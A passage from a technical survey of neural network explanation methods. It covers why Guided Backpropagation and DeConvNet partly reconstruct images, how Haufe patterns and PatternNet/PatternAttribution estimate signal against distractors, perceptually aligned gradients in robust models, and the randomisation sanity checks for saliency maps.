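The recovery isn't quite exact even with unlimited filters. The formula scales every patch to the same length, so faint patches come out as strong as bright ones. Nie and colleagues obtain the original image by assuming all patches have equal length to begin with.

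Small patches need fewer filters for a good average because the number required grows with the number of values in a patch. For patches of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand filters are needed to keep the error below 0.1. A neuron connected to an entire photograph of 224 × 224 pixels receives 150,528 values. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters produced a recognisable cat under Guided Backpropagation, while a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden neurons produced noise. Even with 70,000 hidden neurons and a smaller version of the image, a fully connected network did worse than a convolutional one with 64 filters.

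DeConvNet needs max-pooling to get the same effect. Its rule doesn't depend on which neurons were active, but the switches send values back only to the neurons that had the largest activation in their window, and these were usually active. The switches therefore have much the same effect as the missing condition z > 0. The match is imperfect because a window can contain several active neurons or none, which may explain the odd textures in DeConvNet pictures. When Nie and colleagues added max-pooling to their random network, DeConvNet produced a recognisable image instead of noise. The theory also fits the failure that Springenberg and colleagues saw in a network without pooling. Zeiler and Fergus had already said that their reconstructions resembled the original image because of the switches.

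Training makes the recovery partial instead of full, because trained filters cover only some of the possible patches, and a patch that activates no filter disappears. First-layer filters often detect edges, so patches without edges tend to drop out, and later layers remove more. Nie and colleagues found that the convolutional layers do this filtering in VGG-16, a widely used image classifier. Replacing the trained weights of the later, fully connected layers with random ones barely changed the Guided Backpropagation picture.

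This also suggests why the class matters so little. All classes share the convolutional layers, and the class affects the picture only through the final layers. If the pictures for individual neurons in the first fully connected layer are nearly identical, then any sum of them with positive coefficients gives nearly the same picture. Nie and colleagues support this premise by showing that the weights into two randomly chosen neurons have very similar distributions. This doesn't establish that the pictures are nearly identical, because two neurons can have the same distribution of weights arranged differently.

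The direct evidence is stronger. Across 10,000 photographs, the average distance between the maps for two randomly chosen classes was much larger for the gradient than for DeConvNet or Guided Backpropagation, in both trained and untrained networks. When a photograph of a panda was altered imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat, the gradient map changed considerably, but the other two hardly changed.

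In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) consider it unsurprising that maps for different classes look similar. An image classifier detects all the important features in the same way for every class, and only the last layer combines them into separate scores. This is a reasonable response to the criticism that the maps are insensitive to class, since two scores can depend on the same part of an image. But it doesn't apply to the random network, where Guided Backpropagation returns the image because of the method's own rules, so a clear picture of a cat isn't evidence that the network has learned anything about cats.

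### When does a plain gradient point along the signal?

For a linear model, the best weights are proportional to N⁻¹a_s, where a_s is the signal direction and N is the covariance matrix of the noise, meaning everything in the input except the signal. These weights point along the signal when the noise is independent across inputs and has the same variance in each, because N is then a multiple of the identity matrix.

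Suppose the distractor e in the two-input example has variance 1, and each coordinate also receives independent noise with variance t. The best weights are then proportional to (1 + t, −1). The table uses these weights, scaled so that y keeps its correct size, and shows the model's output for an input without the added noise.

| Added noise t | Weights | Output without the added noise |
|---|---|---|
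| 0 | (1, −1) | y |
| 1 | (1, −0.5) | y + 0.5e |
| 9 | (1, −0.1) | y + 0.9e |

The gradient turns towards the signal direction, (1, 0), but only because the model stops cancelling the distractor. Adding noise to the training inputs produces this effect, so the map shows the signal better but the model becomes less accurate on clean data.

Something similar happens in deep networks after adversarial training, which means training them on inputs with small changes chosen to cause a wrong answer, so that they learn to resist such changes. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reports that the gradients of these networks line up with visible features such as edges, while the gradients of standard networks look like noise. Other researchers found the same in networks trained with random noise, and the property is now called "perceptually aligned gradients".

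Several theoretical results connect robustness with the direction of the gradient, but they do not all refer to the same direction. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) analyses two classes with bell-shaped distributions and shows that adversarial training can turn the gradient towards the line between the class averages, which is the signal direction. In this setting, robust training also keeps the model from being the most accurate classifier, as in the table above. *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training* (2020) relates robustness to the alignment between the gradient and a line joining inputs of two neighbouring classes, but only for locally linear models, and notes that its assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly for complex data. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) argues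 that adversarial training aligns the gradient with that of the true class probability. An ideal model of the two-input example has the gradient (1, −1), so aligning with the true class probability means aligning with the filter.

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether the pixels with the largest gradients are the useful ones. They kept a given share of each image's pixels, choosing those with the largest gradients, then trained a new model on the masked images and measured its accuracy. They did the same with the pixels that had the smallest gradients. If gradients highlight useful pixels, the first model should be more accurate. Across four image datasets, adversarially trained networks passed this test fairly consistently, while standard networks sometimes failed badly.

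Shah and colleagues also built images in which the location of the signal is known. Each image has two blocks stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten digit, which determines the class, and the other always contains the same meaningless square. The gradients of standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of robust networks highlighted only the digit. The square never varies, so there was no noise in it to cancel. Shah and colleagues attribute the highlighting of the square to "feature leakage", in which the gradient also marks places where the digit appears in other images. They proved that this happens in a simplified version of the task for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Gradients can therefore fail to isolate the signal for reasons unrelated to distractors.

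A third reason applies to gradients of class scores. As *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) recounts, Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same function of the image to every score therefore changes each score's gradient but none of the probabilities. The gradients of the probabilities also stay the same, so using them instead avoids this problem.

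### Robustness off the data manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer the most developed explanation of why robust networks have clearer gradients. Most arrangements of pixels look like static, so realistic images occupy only a thin region of the space of all possible images. Mathematicians model this region as a curved surface called a manifold. At each image, directions along the surface lead to other realistic images, and directions at right angles to it lead away from them.

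They define off-manifold robustness by comparing how much the output changes under noise u and under u_off, the part of the noise that points off the surface:

ρ = E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²]

A small ρ means that changes leading away from realistic images have little effect on the model's output. Their first theorem states that, as the noise becomes very small, ρ approaches the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. Small noise changes the output by the dot product of the gradient and the noise. If the noise is equal in all directions, the mean square of that product is proportional to the gradient's squared length, and the same holds for the off-manifold parts.

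The theorem is almost a restatement, and it is harder to explain why robust training would favour gradients that lie along the surface. One way to make a model robust is to penalise the squared length of its gradient. This penalty splits into a part along the surface and a part off it. Reducing the part along the surface makes it harder for the model to tell the classes apart, but reducing the other part does not, because there are no training images off the surface. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is not a rigorous proof.

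Their experiments support it. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, using several kinds of robust training at many strengths. They used a second network to estimate 128 directions along the surface at each image. With little or no robust training, the classifiers were more sensitive to noise off the surface than along it. As the strength increased, sensitivity off the surface fell while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. Beyond some strength, both fell and accuracy dropped steeply.

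Srinivas and colleagues measured how natural the gradients looked by comparing them with the output of a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. The model estimates the score, the direction in which an image would become more probable. The similarity at first increased with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined. Srinivas and colleagues call these three stages weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness. "Bayes-aligned" refers to the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best classifier possible with full knowledge of how the data are generated.

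This comparison doesn't separate signal from distractor, because the score of a photograph covers its background as well as its subject. The main CIFAR-10 comparison even used a diffusion model without class information, although a version with class information gave similar results. In the two-input example, the data fill the whole plane, so (1, −1) points along the data manifold, as (1, 0) does.

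Srinivas and colleagues therefore distinguish the data manifold from a smaller signal manifold. For each image, they imagine a mask that selects as few pixels as possible while leaving the rest statistically independent of the label. The selected pixels are the signal and the rest are the distractor. When the task is to tell cats from dogs, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor, as long as the background doesn't depend on which animal is shown. Srinivas and colleagues concede that some datasets have no such division, for instance when every part of the image contains information about the class.

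Their second theorem states that the gradients of a Bayes-optimal classifier lie on the signal manifold. The proof starts from

∇ log p(i | x) = ∇ log p(x | i) − Σ_j p(j | x) ∇ log p(x | j)

where i and j are classes and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the image. If the distractor part of ∇ log p(x | j) is the same for every class, it cancels, because the probabilities p(j | x) add up to 1.

But independence from the label doesn't make that part the same for every class. In the two-input example, the mask would leave out the second coordinate, a suppressor, as distractor. That coordinate depends on y once the first is known, so the terms no longer cancel. Wilming and colleagues derived the Bayes-optimal classifier for data with a suppressor variable and found that its gradient gives the suppressor a non-zero weight. The two-input example also contradicts Srinivas and colleagues' argument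 that a linear model minimises its error by giving zero weight to any input uncorrelated with the label, since the best weights there are (1, −1).

The theorem holds if the distractor pixels provide no information about the label even when the signal pixels are known. Photographs can violate this condition. If lighting affects both the animal and the background, a classifier can use the background to estimate the lighting and correct for its effect on the animal, even though the lighting doesn't differ between cat and dog photographs.

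Srinivas and colleagues tested the distinction on images of a handwritten digit with a letter "A" above or below it, adding noise to either the digit or the letter. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the relative difference was much larger in a robust network. The letter is always the same and shares no noise with the digit, so the network cannot use it to cancel noise. The experiment shows that robust networks ignore irrelevant objects, but it does not test distractors that pull the filter away from the signal.

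Later work has mostly used this account without testing it on such distractors. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) relies on it when choosing adversarially trained networks to measure distances between images. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) cites it as a possible reason why attacks that reconstruct private training data work better on robust models, and compares gradient alignment with attack success across 48 models. This comparison measures alignment with the images that the attacker's generator can produce, which include distractors too.

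## How can the signal be estimated from data?

The signal can be located by combining a linear model's weights with the data, but not from the weights alone. Haufe and colleagues showed how to do this for researchers who decode brain recordings and want to know where in the brain the decoded activity comes from. Kindermans and colleagues later applied the same idea to every neuron of a deep network.

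### From filters to patterns

Haufe and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model. A backward model computes hidden quantities, such as what a patient intends, from the measurements. A forward model describes how those quantities produce the measurements:

backward: ŝ = Wᵀx

forward: x = Aŝ + ε

Here x is the list of measurements, ŝ is the list of extracted quantities and ε is noise. Each column of W is a filter. Each column of A is a pattern, whose entries give the strength and sign with which one extracted quantity appears in each measurement channel. Classifiers are backward models, so their weights are filters. Haufe and colleagues proved that every linear backward model has exactly one forward model whose noise is uncorrelated with the extracted quantities. Its patterns are

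A = Cov(x) W Cov(ŝ)⁻¹

where Cov(x) is the covariance matrix of the measurements and Cov(ŝ) that of the extracted quantities.

For a single extracted quantity ŝ, the formula follows from x = aŝ + ε. If all variables have zero mean, multiplying both sides by ŝ and averaging over the data gives Cov(x, ŝ) = a Var(ŝ), because the noise term averages to zero. Since ŝ = w · x, the left side equals Cov(x)w, and dividing by Var(ŝ) gives the pattern a = Cov(x)w / Var(ŝ).

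In the two-input example, let y and e each have a variance of 1, which means allowing y to go beyond the range from −1 to 1. The first coordinate, y + e, then has a variance of 2. The second, e, has a variance of 1, and the covariance between them is also 1:

Cov(x) = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]

Cov(x)w = (2 × 1 − 1 × 1, 1 × 1 − 1 × 1) = (1, 0)

The output is y, which has a variance of 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), the signal direction a_s. The formula also gives a pattern proportional to (1, 0) for the classifier from the first section, even though its weights are proportional to (1, 2), with twice as much weight on the uninformative channel as on the informative one.

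Haufe and colleagues tested the formula on 100 simulated datasets from an 8 × 8 grid of sensors. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. They trained classifiers, then correlated the weights and the patterns computed from them with the true signal pattern. The correlation was 0.44 for the weights of an ordinary classifier, and 0.65 or 0.76 with one of two common penalties on large weights. For the patterns, it was between 0.96 and 0.99. All the classifiers, even those with penalties, put large weights on the upper right corner, which contained no signal.

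The true signal in real recordings is unknown, but physics provides a partial check because the electrical field of a single source in the brain spreads over the scalp in a predictable way. For five rhythms extracted from scalp recordings of a person at rest, the field of a single source matched each pattern with a correlation of at least 0.96. The highest correlation for any of the filters was 0.56.

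The formula is now a routine step in this field. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, for example, applies it to magnetic brain recordings with a standard software toolbox. The paper uses only the size of each entry in the result, because the sign can depend on arbitrary choices such as how the classes are labelled.

A pattern can depend very little on the model. Ordinary least-squares regression gives the weights w = Cov(x)⁻¹Cov(x, y), so converting them to a pattern by multiplying by Cov(x) leaves Cov(x, y), the covariance of each channel with the target. This can be computed without training a model. In the simulation, it recovered the true pattern about as well as the converted weights did.

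The formula estimates the pattern from the model's output, even when that output differs from the target. If the model in the two-input example has weights of (1, −0.5), its output is y + 0.5e and the formula gives a pattern of (1.2, 0.4). The second coordinate appears to contain signal because the output still contains noise. Haufe and colleagues warn about this effect and suggest checking how accurately a model decodes its target before interpreting its patterns.

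### A test for signal estimates

Kindermans and colleagues begin with what a signal estimate has to satisfy. Let S(x) be a rule that guesses the signal in an input, and call what remains, x − S(x), the residual. If the neuron has learned its task well, the signal must account for the whole output and the residual for none of it:

w · S(x) = y and w · (x − S(x)) = 0

These conditions are far too weak. Any direction u with w · u ≠ 0 gives an estimate that meets both:

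S(x) = u y / (w · u)

For the input (0.6, 0.1), whose output is 0.5, the direction (1, 0) gives the true signal, (0.5, 0). The direction (0, 1) gives (0, −0.5), and (3, 1) gives (0.75, 0.25). The filter maps all three estimates to 0.5.

A further requirement comes from looking at many inputs at once. If an estimate has captured the signal, the residuals should contain no information about y. Kindermans and colleagues measure this with

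ρ(S) = 1 − max_v corr(w · x, v · (x − S(x)))

Here v is a second weight vector, fitted by regression to predict the neuron's output from the residual as well as possible. A value of 1 means that no weighted sum of the residual's entries correlates with the output, and lower values mean that the residual still contains some of the signal.

This measure distinguishes incorrect candidates from the true signal. If S(x) = (0, −y), the residual is (y + e, y + e). When y and e have equal variances, y + e has a correlation of 0.71 with y, so ρ is 0.29. The true signal, (y, 0), leaves the residual (e, e), which is uncorrelated with y, so ρ is 1. The filter cannot distinguish the two candidates because it maps both residuals to zero.

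### Four estimators

Kindermans and colleagues compare two estimators implicit in earlier methods with two of their own.

The identity estimator, S(x) = x, treats the whole input as signal. It underlies the z-rule and gradient times input. The filter-based estimator assumes that the signal points along the weights:

S(x) = w (w · x) / (w · w)

This assumption underlies DeConvNet, Guided Backpropagation and the w²-rule.

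The linear estimator also assumes a fixed direction, S(x) = a(w · x), but learns it from data. The measure ρ is at its maximum when the residual has zero covariance with y, since no choice of v can then produce a correlation. This requires

Cov(x, y) = Cov(S(x), y) = a Var(y)

and therefore a = Cov(x, y) / Var(y), where y is the neuron's own output. This is the formula of Haufe and colleagues for a single extracted quantity.

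| Estimator | Signal | Residual | Attribution | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | (0.6, 0.1) | (0, 0) | (0.6, −0.1) | no residual to test |
| Filter-based | (0.25, −0.25) | (0.35, 0.35) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.55 |
| Linear | (0.5, 0) | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.5, 0) | 1 |
| Two-component | (0.5, 0) | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.5, 0) | 1 |

The attributions are the elementwise product of the weights and the estimated signal. The linear and two-component estimators, which differ only when ReLUs are involved, estimate both the signal and the attribution correctly.

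A ReLU outputs zero for every negative sum, so its neuron needs to cancel distractors only in the inputs that activate it. The inputs that leave it inactive may have a different signal and a different distractor. The two-component estimator therefore learns one pattern for each case:

S(x) = a₊(w · x) if w · x > 0, and a₋(w · x) otherwise

The positive pattern is

a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) / (w · (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]))

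where E₊ is the average over the inputs that activate the neuron and E is the average over all inputs. The negative pattern has the same form, with averages over the other inputs.

A small network that appeared in the previous section shows why a single pattern can be wrong:

f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

On the two-input data, the first hidden neuron outputs y when y is positive, the second outputs −y when y is negative, and f always equals y. Suppose positive and negative values of y are equally common and similar in size. The linear estimator averages over both cases and assigns the output neuron the pattern (0.5, −0.5). For y = 0.5, it estimates a hidden-layer signal of (0.25, −0.25), but the hidden activations are (0.5, 0), and a ReLU cannot output −0.25. The two-component estimator uses only the inputs with a positive output, which gives the pattern (1, 0) and the correct signal,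 (0.5, 0).

The choice of averages in the formula for a₊ matters. With the formula as Kindermans and colleagues print it, the two-component estimator doesn't always reduce to the linear one when the relation between input and output is linear, although they state that it does. For example, if e averages 1 instead of 0, and y is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the formula gives a₊ = (2.5, 1.5), although the signal direction is still (1, 0).

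Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, write the formula with E₊[y] in place of E[y]. It then simplifies to

a₊ = Cov₊(x)w / (w · Cov₊(x)w)

where Cov₊(x) is the covariance matrix of the inputs that activate the neuron. This version returns (1, 0) in the same example. The difference could matter in deep networks, because the inputs to hidden layers are usually outputs of ReLUs, and these have averages above zero.

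### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Once every neuron has a positive pattern, the same set of patterns yields two kinds of explanation. PatternNet estimates the signal, and PatternAttribution estimates the contribution of each input. Both start with the output score and send it back through the layers as a gradient calculation would, but with different multipliers in place of the weights:

PatternNet: s_i = Σ_j a_ij [y_j > 0] s_j

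PatternAttribution: R_i = Σ_j w_ij a_ij [y_j > 0] R_j

Here w_ij is the weight from input i to neuron j, a_ij is the matching entry of the neuron's positive pattern, and y_j is the neuron's sum on the forward pass. The bracket is 1 for active neurons and 0 for inactive ones, as in the gradient.

The rule for PatternAttribution comes from deep Taylor decomposition with a learned root point, x₀ = x − a₊(w · x). For a single neuron, the share of input i is w_i(x_i − x₀_i) / (w · x). Substituting the root point cancels w · x and leaves w_i a₊,i.

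PatternNet and PatternAttribution both return (0.5, 0) in the two-input example, but they differ when the signal direction is (2, 1), the case in which the z-plus rule failed. For y = 0.5, PatternNet then returns the signal, (1, 0.5), and PatternAttribution returns the ideal attribution, (1, −0.5), because the learned patterns change with the covariances.

For a single neuron, the multipliers w_i a_i add up to 1, so PatternAttribution passes on exactly the relevance the neuron received. Across several layers, some relevance can be lost. A neuron's pattern is the same for every input that activates it, so it can assign relevance to an inactive neuron in the layer below, and the next step discards that share. In the small network above, the linear estimator's pattern gives each hidden neuron 0.25 of the output of 0.5. The second hidden neuron is inactive, so the final attribution is (0.25,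 0) and half the output is missing. The two-component patterns avoid this loss in this network, but they are not guaranteed to avoid it in general.

PatternNet and PatternAttribution have nearly the same implementation. Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, implements PatternNet as a gradient calculation with exchanged weights, then obtains PatternAttribution by changing a single function so that it returns the weights times the patterns.

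PatternNet's visualizations of photographs look close to the originals, and Kindermans and colleagues note that it produces them without the extra ReLUs of Guided Backpropagation. This resemblance is weak evidence by itself that PatternNet estimates the signal well, because Guided Backpropagation can recover a photograph from a network with random weights, and Sixt and colleagues found that PatternNet's backward pass tends to converge to a single direction.

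### Measuring the estimators in VGG-16

Measuring ρ for a real network's neurons is a way to test whether the network needs learned patterns, without looking at pictures. Kindermans and colleagues did this for VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers followed by three dense layers, in which every neuron receives input from the whole layer below. They used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They fit the patterns on the first half of the training images and then used the second half to fit the vectors v, which are used to detect signal left in the residuals. They measured ρ on the 50,000 validation images, which neither step had used.

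| Estimator | Convolutional layers | Dense layers |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | removes almost no correlation | removes almost no correlation |
| Filter-based | removes some in the first layer, little in higher ones | little better than random |
| Linear | removes much more than the filter | leaves considerable correlation |
| Two-component | similar to linear in all but one layer | best |

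If the weights of these neurons pointed along their signals, the filter-based estimator would have scored well in every layer. It did so only in the first layer, and only to a limited extent. Weights and patterns are apparently similar there. DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation therefore make a poor assumption for most of this network when they treat the weights as the direction of the signal.

A low ρ shows that the weights are a bad guide to the signal, but not that training made them so in order to cancel distractors. This is slightly weaker than the conclusion of Kindermans and colleagues, that the network operates largely in a regime where distractors determine the weights. For a linear neuron, the filter and the pattern point the same way only if multiplying the filter by Cov(x) leaves its direction unchanged. When inputs are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels are, this fails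 for most weight vectors, including random ones. Repeating the measurement on an untrained VGG-16 would help to separate the effect of training from that of correlated inputs.

The high scores of the learned estimators are less surprising, because Kindermans and colleagues derived the linear estimator by setting the covariance between residual and output to zero, which is the condition for a perfect ρ on the data used for fitting. The validation scores show that the patterns generalise to new photographs, but they don't test the definition of signal. The comparison between the two learned estimators is more useful, since both aim at the same condition. The linear estimator's weaker results in the dense layers fit the argument that neurons with ReLUs need separate patterns for their active and inactive states. The two-component estimator also did best in the paper's image degradation test.

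Fitting the patterns took three to four hours on four graphics processors, compared with several days to train the network. Computing ρ exactly would have required a separate regression for every weight vector in the network, so Kindermans and colleagues approximated it by gradient descent, which took about 24 hours per estimator on one processor. Only researchers comparing estimators need to compute ρ. Once the patterns are fitted, each explanation takes about as much computation as a gradient. *iNNvestigate neural networks!* (Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2018) presented the first reference implementation and reported fitting patterns on ImageNet in less than an hour with one processor.

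### Can a bad estimate score well?

The measure ρ checks whether the residual contains signal. It doesn't check whether the estimate contains distractor. Harbecke, Schwarzenberg and Alt (2018), in *Learning Explanations from Language Data*, demonstrate this with an artificial estimator that adds a share m of the distractor to the true signal:

S_m(x) = s + m d

Its residual is (1 − m)d, which contains only distractor and so has no correlation with the output. With m = 0.9, the estimated signal in the two-input example is (0.59, 0.09), which is almost the entire input, yet ρ is 1. As m approaches 1, the estimator approaches the identity, which learned patterns were supposed to improve on. The VGG-16 comparison does not include the identity estimator, and its ρ would have meant little because it leaves no residual.

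Harbecke and colleagues propose a different measure:

ρ'(S) = max_v₁ corr(w · x, v₁ · S(x)) − max_v₂ corr(w · x, v₂ · (x − S(x)))

The first term is meant to detect noise in the estimated signal, and the second to detect signal in the residual. But the first term doesn't detect the noise in the paper's own example. Choosing v₁ = w gives w · S_m(x) = y, because the filter removes the added distractor, so the correlation is 1 whatever m is. The first term is also 1 for every other estimator that satisfies w · S(x) = y, including all four in the table above, so ρ' is identical to ρ for all of them.

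A measure that penalises S_m would have to do the reverse and measure how much of the estimated signal can be predicted from y. The linear estimator's signal is entirely predictable from y, because it is a fixed direction times y, whereas S_m(x) also contains m d, which y doesn't predict. The objection therefore applies much more to using ρ to rank arbitrary estimators than to the linear estimator itself. Among rules of the form a(w · x), only one direction a leaves a residual that has no covariance with y, and S_m does not have this form. Restricting the estimate to a fixed direction excludes the distractor, and ρ only selects the direction.

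Harbecke and colleagues also tried PatternAttribution on text. They trained a convolutional network to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, using 150 filters that each cover two neighbouring words. The network achieved an F₁ score of 0.875, which combines precision and recall. It represents each word as a list of numbers, so they added up the attributions of those numbers to get one score per word. Word pairs with a clear sentiment received large scores, while common words such as articles received small or zero scores. Highlighted words always appeared next to other highlighted words, as expected from two-word filters.

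They call these explanations meaningful, but they judged them by reading examples and did not compare them with another method. The experiment shows that the method can be used outside vision but provides little evidence about whether the scores are right.

### What the method assumes

PatternNet treats every neuron separately and adds up the results, which can count the same signal more than once. Suppose two neurons copy two inputs, each with variance 1, whose correlation is 0.5. When one input rises by 1, the other tends to rise by 0.5, so the neurons' patterns are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). If both neurons receive a signal of 1 from the layer above, PatternNet returns (1.5, 1.5), although the input that produces these activations is (1, 1). The full formula of Haufe and colleagues avoids this double counting by handling the extracted quantities jointly and multiplying by Cov(ŝ)⁻¹. PatternAttribution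 gives (1, 1) here because each neuron has a weight of zero on the input it doesn't copy, which removes the extra 0.5.

The estimators also assume that, within each regime, the signal is proportional to the neuron's output. A neuron that responds to either of two unrelated textures breaks this assumption even on the positive side of its ReLU. Its positive pattern would blend the two textures, so the estimated signal for a photograph that contains only one would include both. And because ρ is computed using a weighted sum of the residual, it could miss information that is present in a nonlinear form.

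To estimate the signal, users need the network and data, which should resemble the inputs they want to explain. They also need rules for each type of layer. Kindermans and colleagues considered only linear neurons, ReLUs, max-pooling and softmax, and Alber notes that newer architectures may require additional rules.

Gjølbye and colleagues avoid the internal layers altogether. Their method, PatternLocal, treats the model as a single function and applies the pattern formula near one input at a time. It first fits a simple linear model that imitates the network around that input, for instance with LIME. It then collects training examples, gives more influence to those close to the input, and computes

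a = Cov(x, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

where ỹ is the output of the linear imitation and λ is a constant that stabilises the estimate when there are few examples nearby. Using ỹ instead of the true label keeps the explanation tied to the model. For images, the method first reduces the pixels to a smaller number of regions or features, since estimating covariances between thousands of pixels would take too many examples.

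Their demonstration has three inputs, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the label depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best classifier uses the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). At s₁ = 1, s₂ = 2 and d = 0.5, the gradient of this product is (2, 1, −1), so the suppressor x₃ gets a weight of the same magnitude as x₂. If s₁, s₂ and d are independent and s₁ and s₂ have equal variances, multiplying the gradient by the covariance matrix of the whole dataset gives a pattern proportional to (2, 1, 0), in which x₃ has zero weight.

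Gjølbye and colleagues state this result for any neighbourhood that weights all directions equally, but their derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. In a small neighbourhood, the weighting makes the examples vary about equally in every direction, so the pattern moves back towards the gradient. With bell-shaped weighting of standard deviation 1, and s₁, s₂ and d all of variance 1, the pattern is proportional to about (2, 1.27, −0.36). A wide neighbourhood removes the suppressor better, but a linear approximation of the network is usually accurate only in a narrow one.

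## Do the explanations change when the network's weights change?

Nobody knows the true signal or the ideal attribution for a photograph, so heat maps can't be checked against a correct answer. A weaker check is to change the network and see whether the map changes too, as it should if it explains that particular network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents two tests based on this idea. One replaces the trained weights with random ones, and the other trains a new network on wrong labels.

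Adebayo and colleagues were motivated partly by how easily a saliency map can look right. They found that some saliency maps look strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness using only the image. That output can even highlight the parts of an object that seem relevant to its class. Someone who judges maps by eye could therefore accept one that contains no information about the network.

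### Random weights and random labels

The parameter randomisation test measures how similar the map for a trained network is to the map for a copy with random weights. The cascading version randomises the copy's layers one after another, from the top down, until the whole network is random. The layer-by-layer version randomises a single layer each time and keeps the trained weights in all the others, which shows how much the map depends on that layer.

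Adebayo and colleagues ran the cascading test in 17 steps on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They also tested smaller networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Their main measure was the Spearman rank correlation, which compares how two maps rank the pixels by score. They computed it with signed scores and with absolute values. For photographs they added two measures designed for pictures. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows and equals 1 for identical pictures. HOG similarity compares the directions of edges. When they compared real maps of photographs with random noise, every average was within 0.005 of zero.

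The label randomisation test shuffles the training labels and trains a network until it predicts more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. The network can only do this by memorising, and it does no better than chance on new images. The test then compares this network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

| Method | Random weights | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | map changes | map changes substantially |
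| Grad-CAM | map changes | map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | signs change, outline stays | signs change, outline stays |
| Guided Backpropagation | map hardly changes | map changes but still covers most of the digit |

Grad-CAM uses the gradient of the class score to weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the Guided Backpropagation map to get a finer one. Its maps also hardly changed when the weights were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that gradients and Grad-CAM pass the test and that the two guided methods fail it.

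Part of the result for the guided methods came from a programming error. Sixt and colleagues repeated the test, got different Guided Backpropagation maps and confirmed a bug in the original code that had kept the maps of both guided methods identical when the early layers were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues therefore overstated the result when they reported no change however much of the network they randomised. The failure for later layers stands, because the Guided Backpropagation map still did not change when Sixt and colleagues randomised the last layer. This fits the theory that Guided Backpropagation partly restores the image, with the convolutional layers determining which parts remain.

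The same caution applies to a striking figure in the original paper. For an X-ray from a task of estimating a child's age from the bones, it shows nearly indistinguishable Guided Backpropagation maps from a trained network and a completely random one. The bug may have affected this comparison, because the random network's early layers were random too.

For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the measured change depends on whether the comparison includes the signs of the attributions. In the ImageNet test, the outline of a bird stayed visible after many randomization steps, and the correlation of absolute values with the original explanation stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply a gradient term by the input, which stays the same when the weights change. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied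 images by random vectors instead of gradients and found that the structure of the image still dominated the result.

For example, suppose the input is (0.6, 0.1) and both gradient entries are independent draws from the same bell curve centred on zero. The first coordinate then gets the larger absolute score about 89% of the time, because its input value is six times as large. Its score is equally likely to be positive or negative.

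Even a plain gradient can resemble the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter across an image, then sums the ReLUs of the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. In a uniform region, neighbouring pixels have the same pattern of active ReLUs and therefore the same gradient, but the pattern changes at an edge. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image, passes the cascading test even though its map for a randomised network still looks like the output of a noisy edge detector.

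### Explaining a different class

Sixt and colleagues extended the tests to many more modified backpropagation methods, including several versions of LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, PatternAttribution and DeepLIFT. They used the ImageNet classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and a small network with four convolutional and two dense layers trained on CIFAR-10. All results came from 200 validation images.

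The random-logit test keeps the weights fixed and changes which logit, or class score before softmax, is explained. It compares the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class, which should differ because the scores differ. For some methods, including PatternAttribution and the z-plus rule, the structural similarity (SSIM) between the two maps was very close to 1, while for the others it was between 0.4 and 0.8. The z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical for the same picture.

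The cascading test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 produced the same two groups. Maps in the insensitive group barely changed even after some of the convolutional layers were randomised. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map, so Sixt and colleagues also compared the original with the inverted map and kept the higher similarity. A reversed sign matters to a user because it turns evidence for a class into evidence against it, but a network's last layers determine much more than one sign for the whole image.

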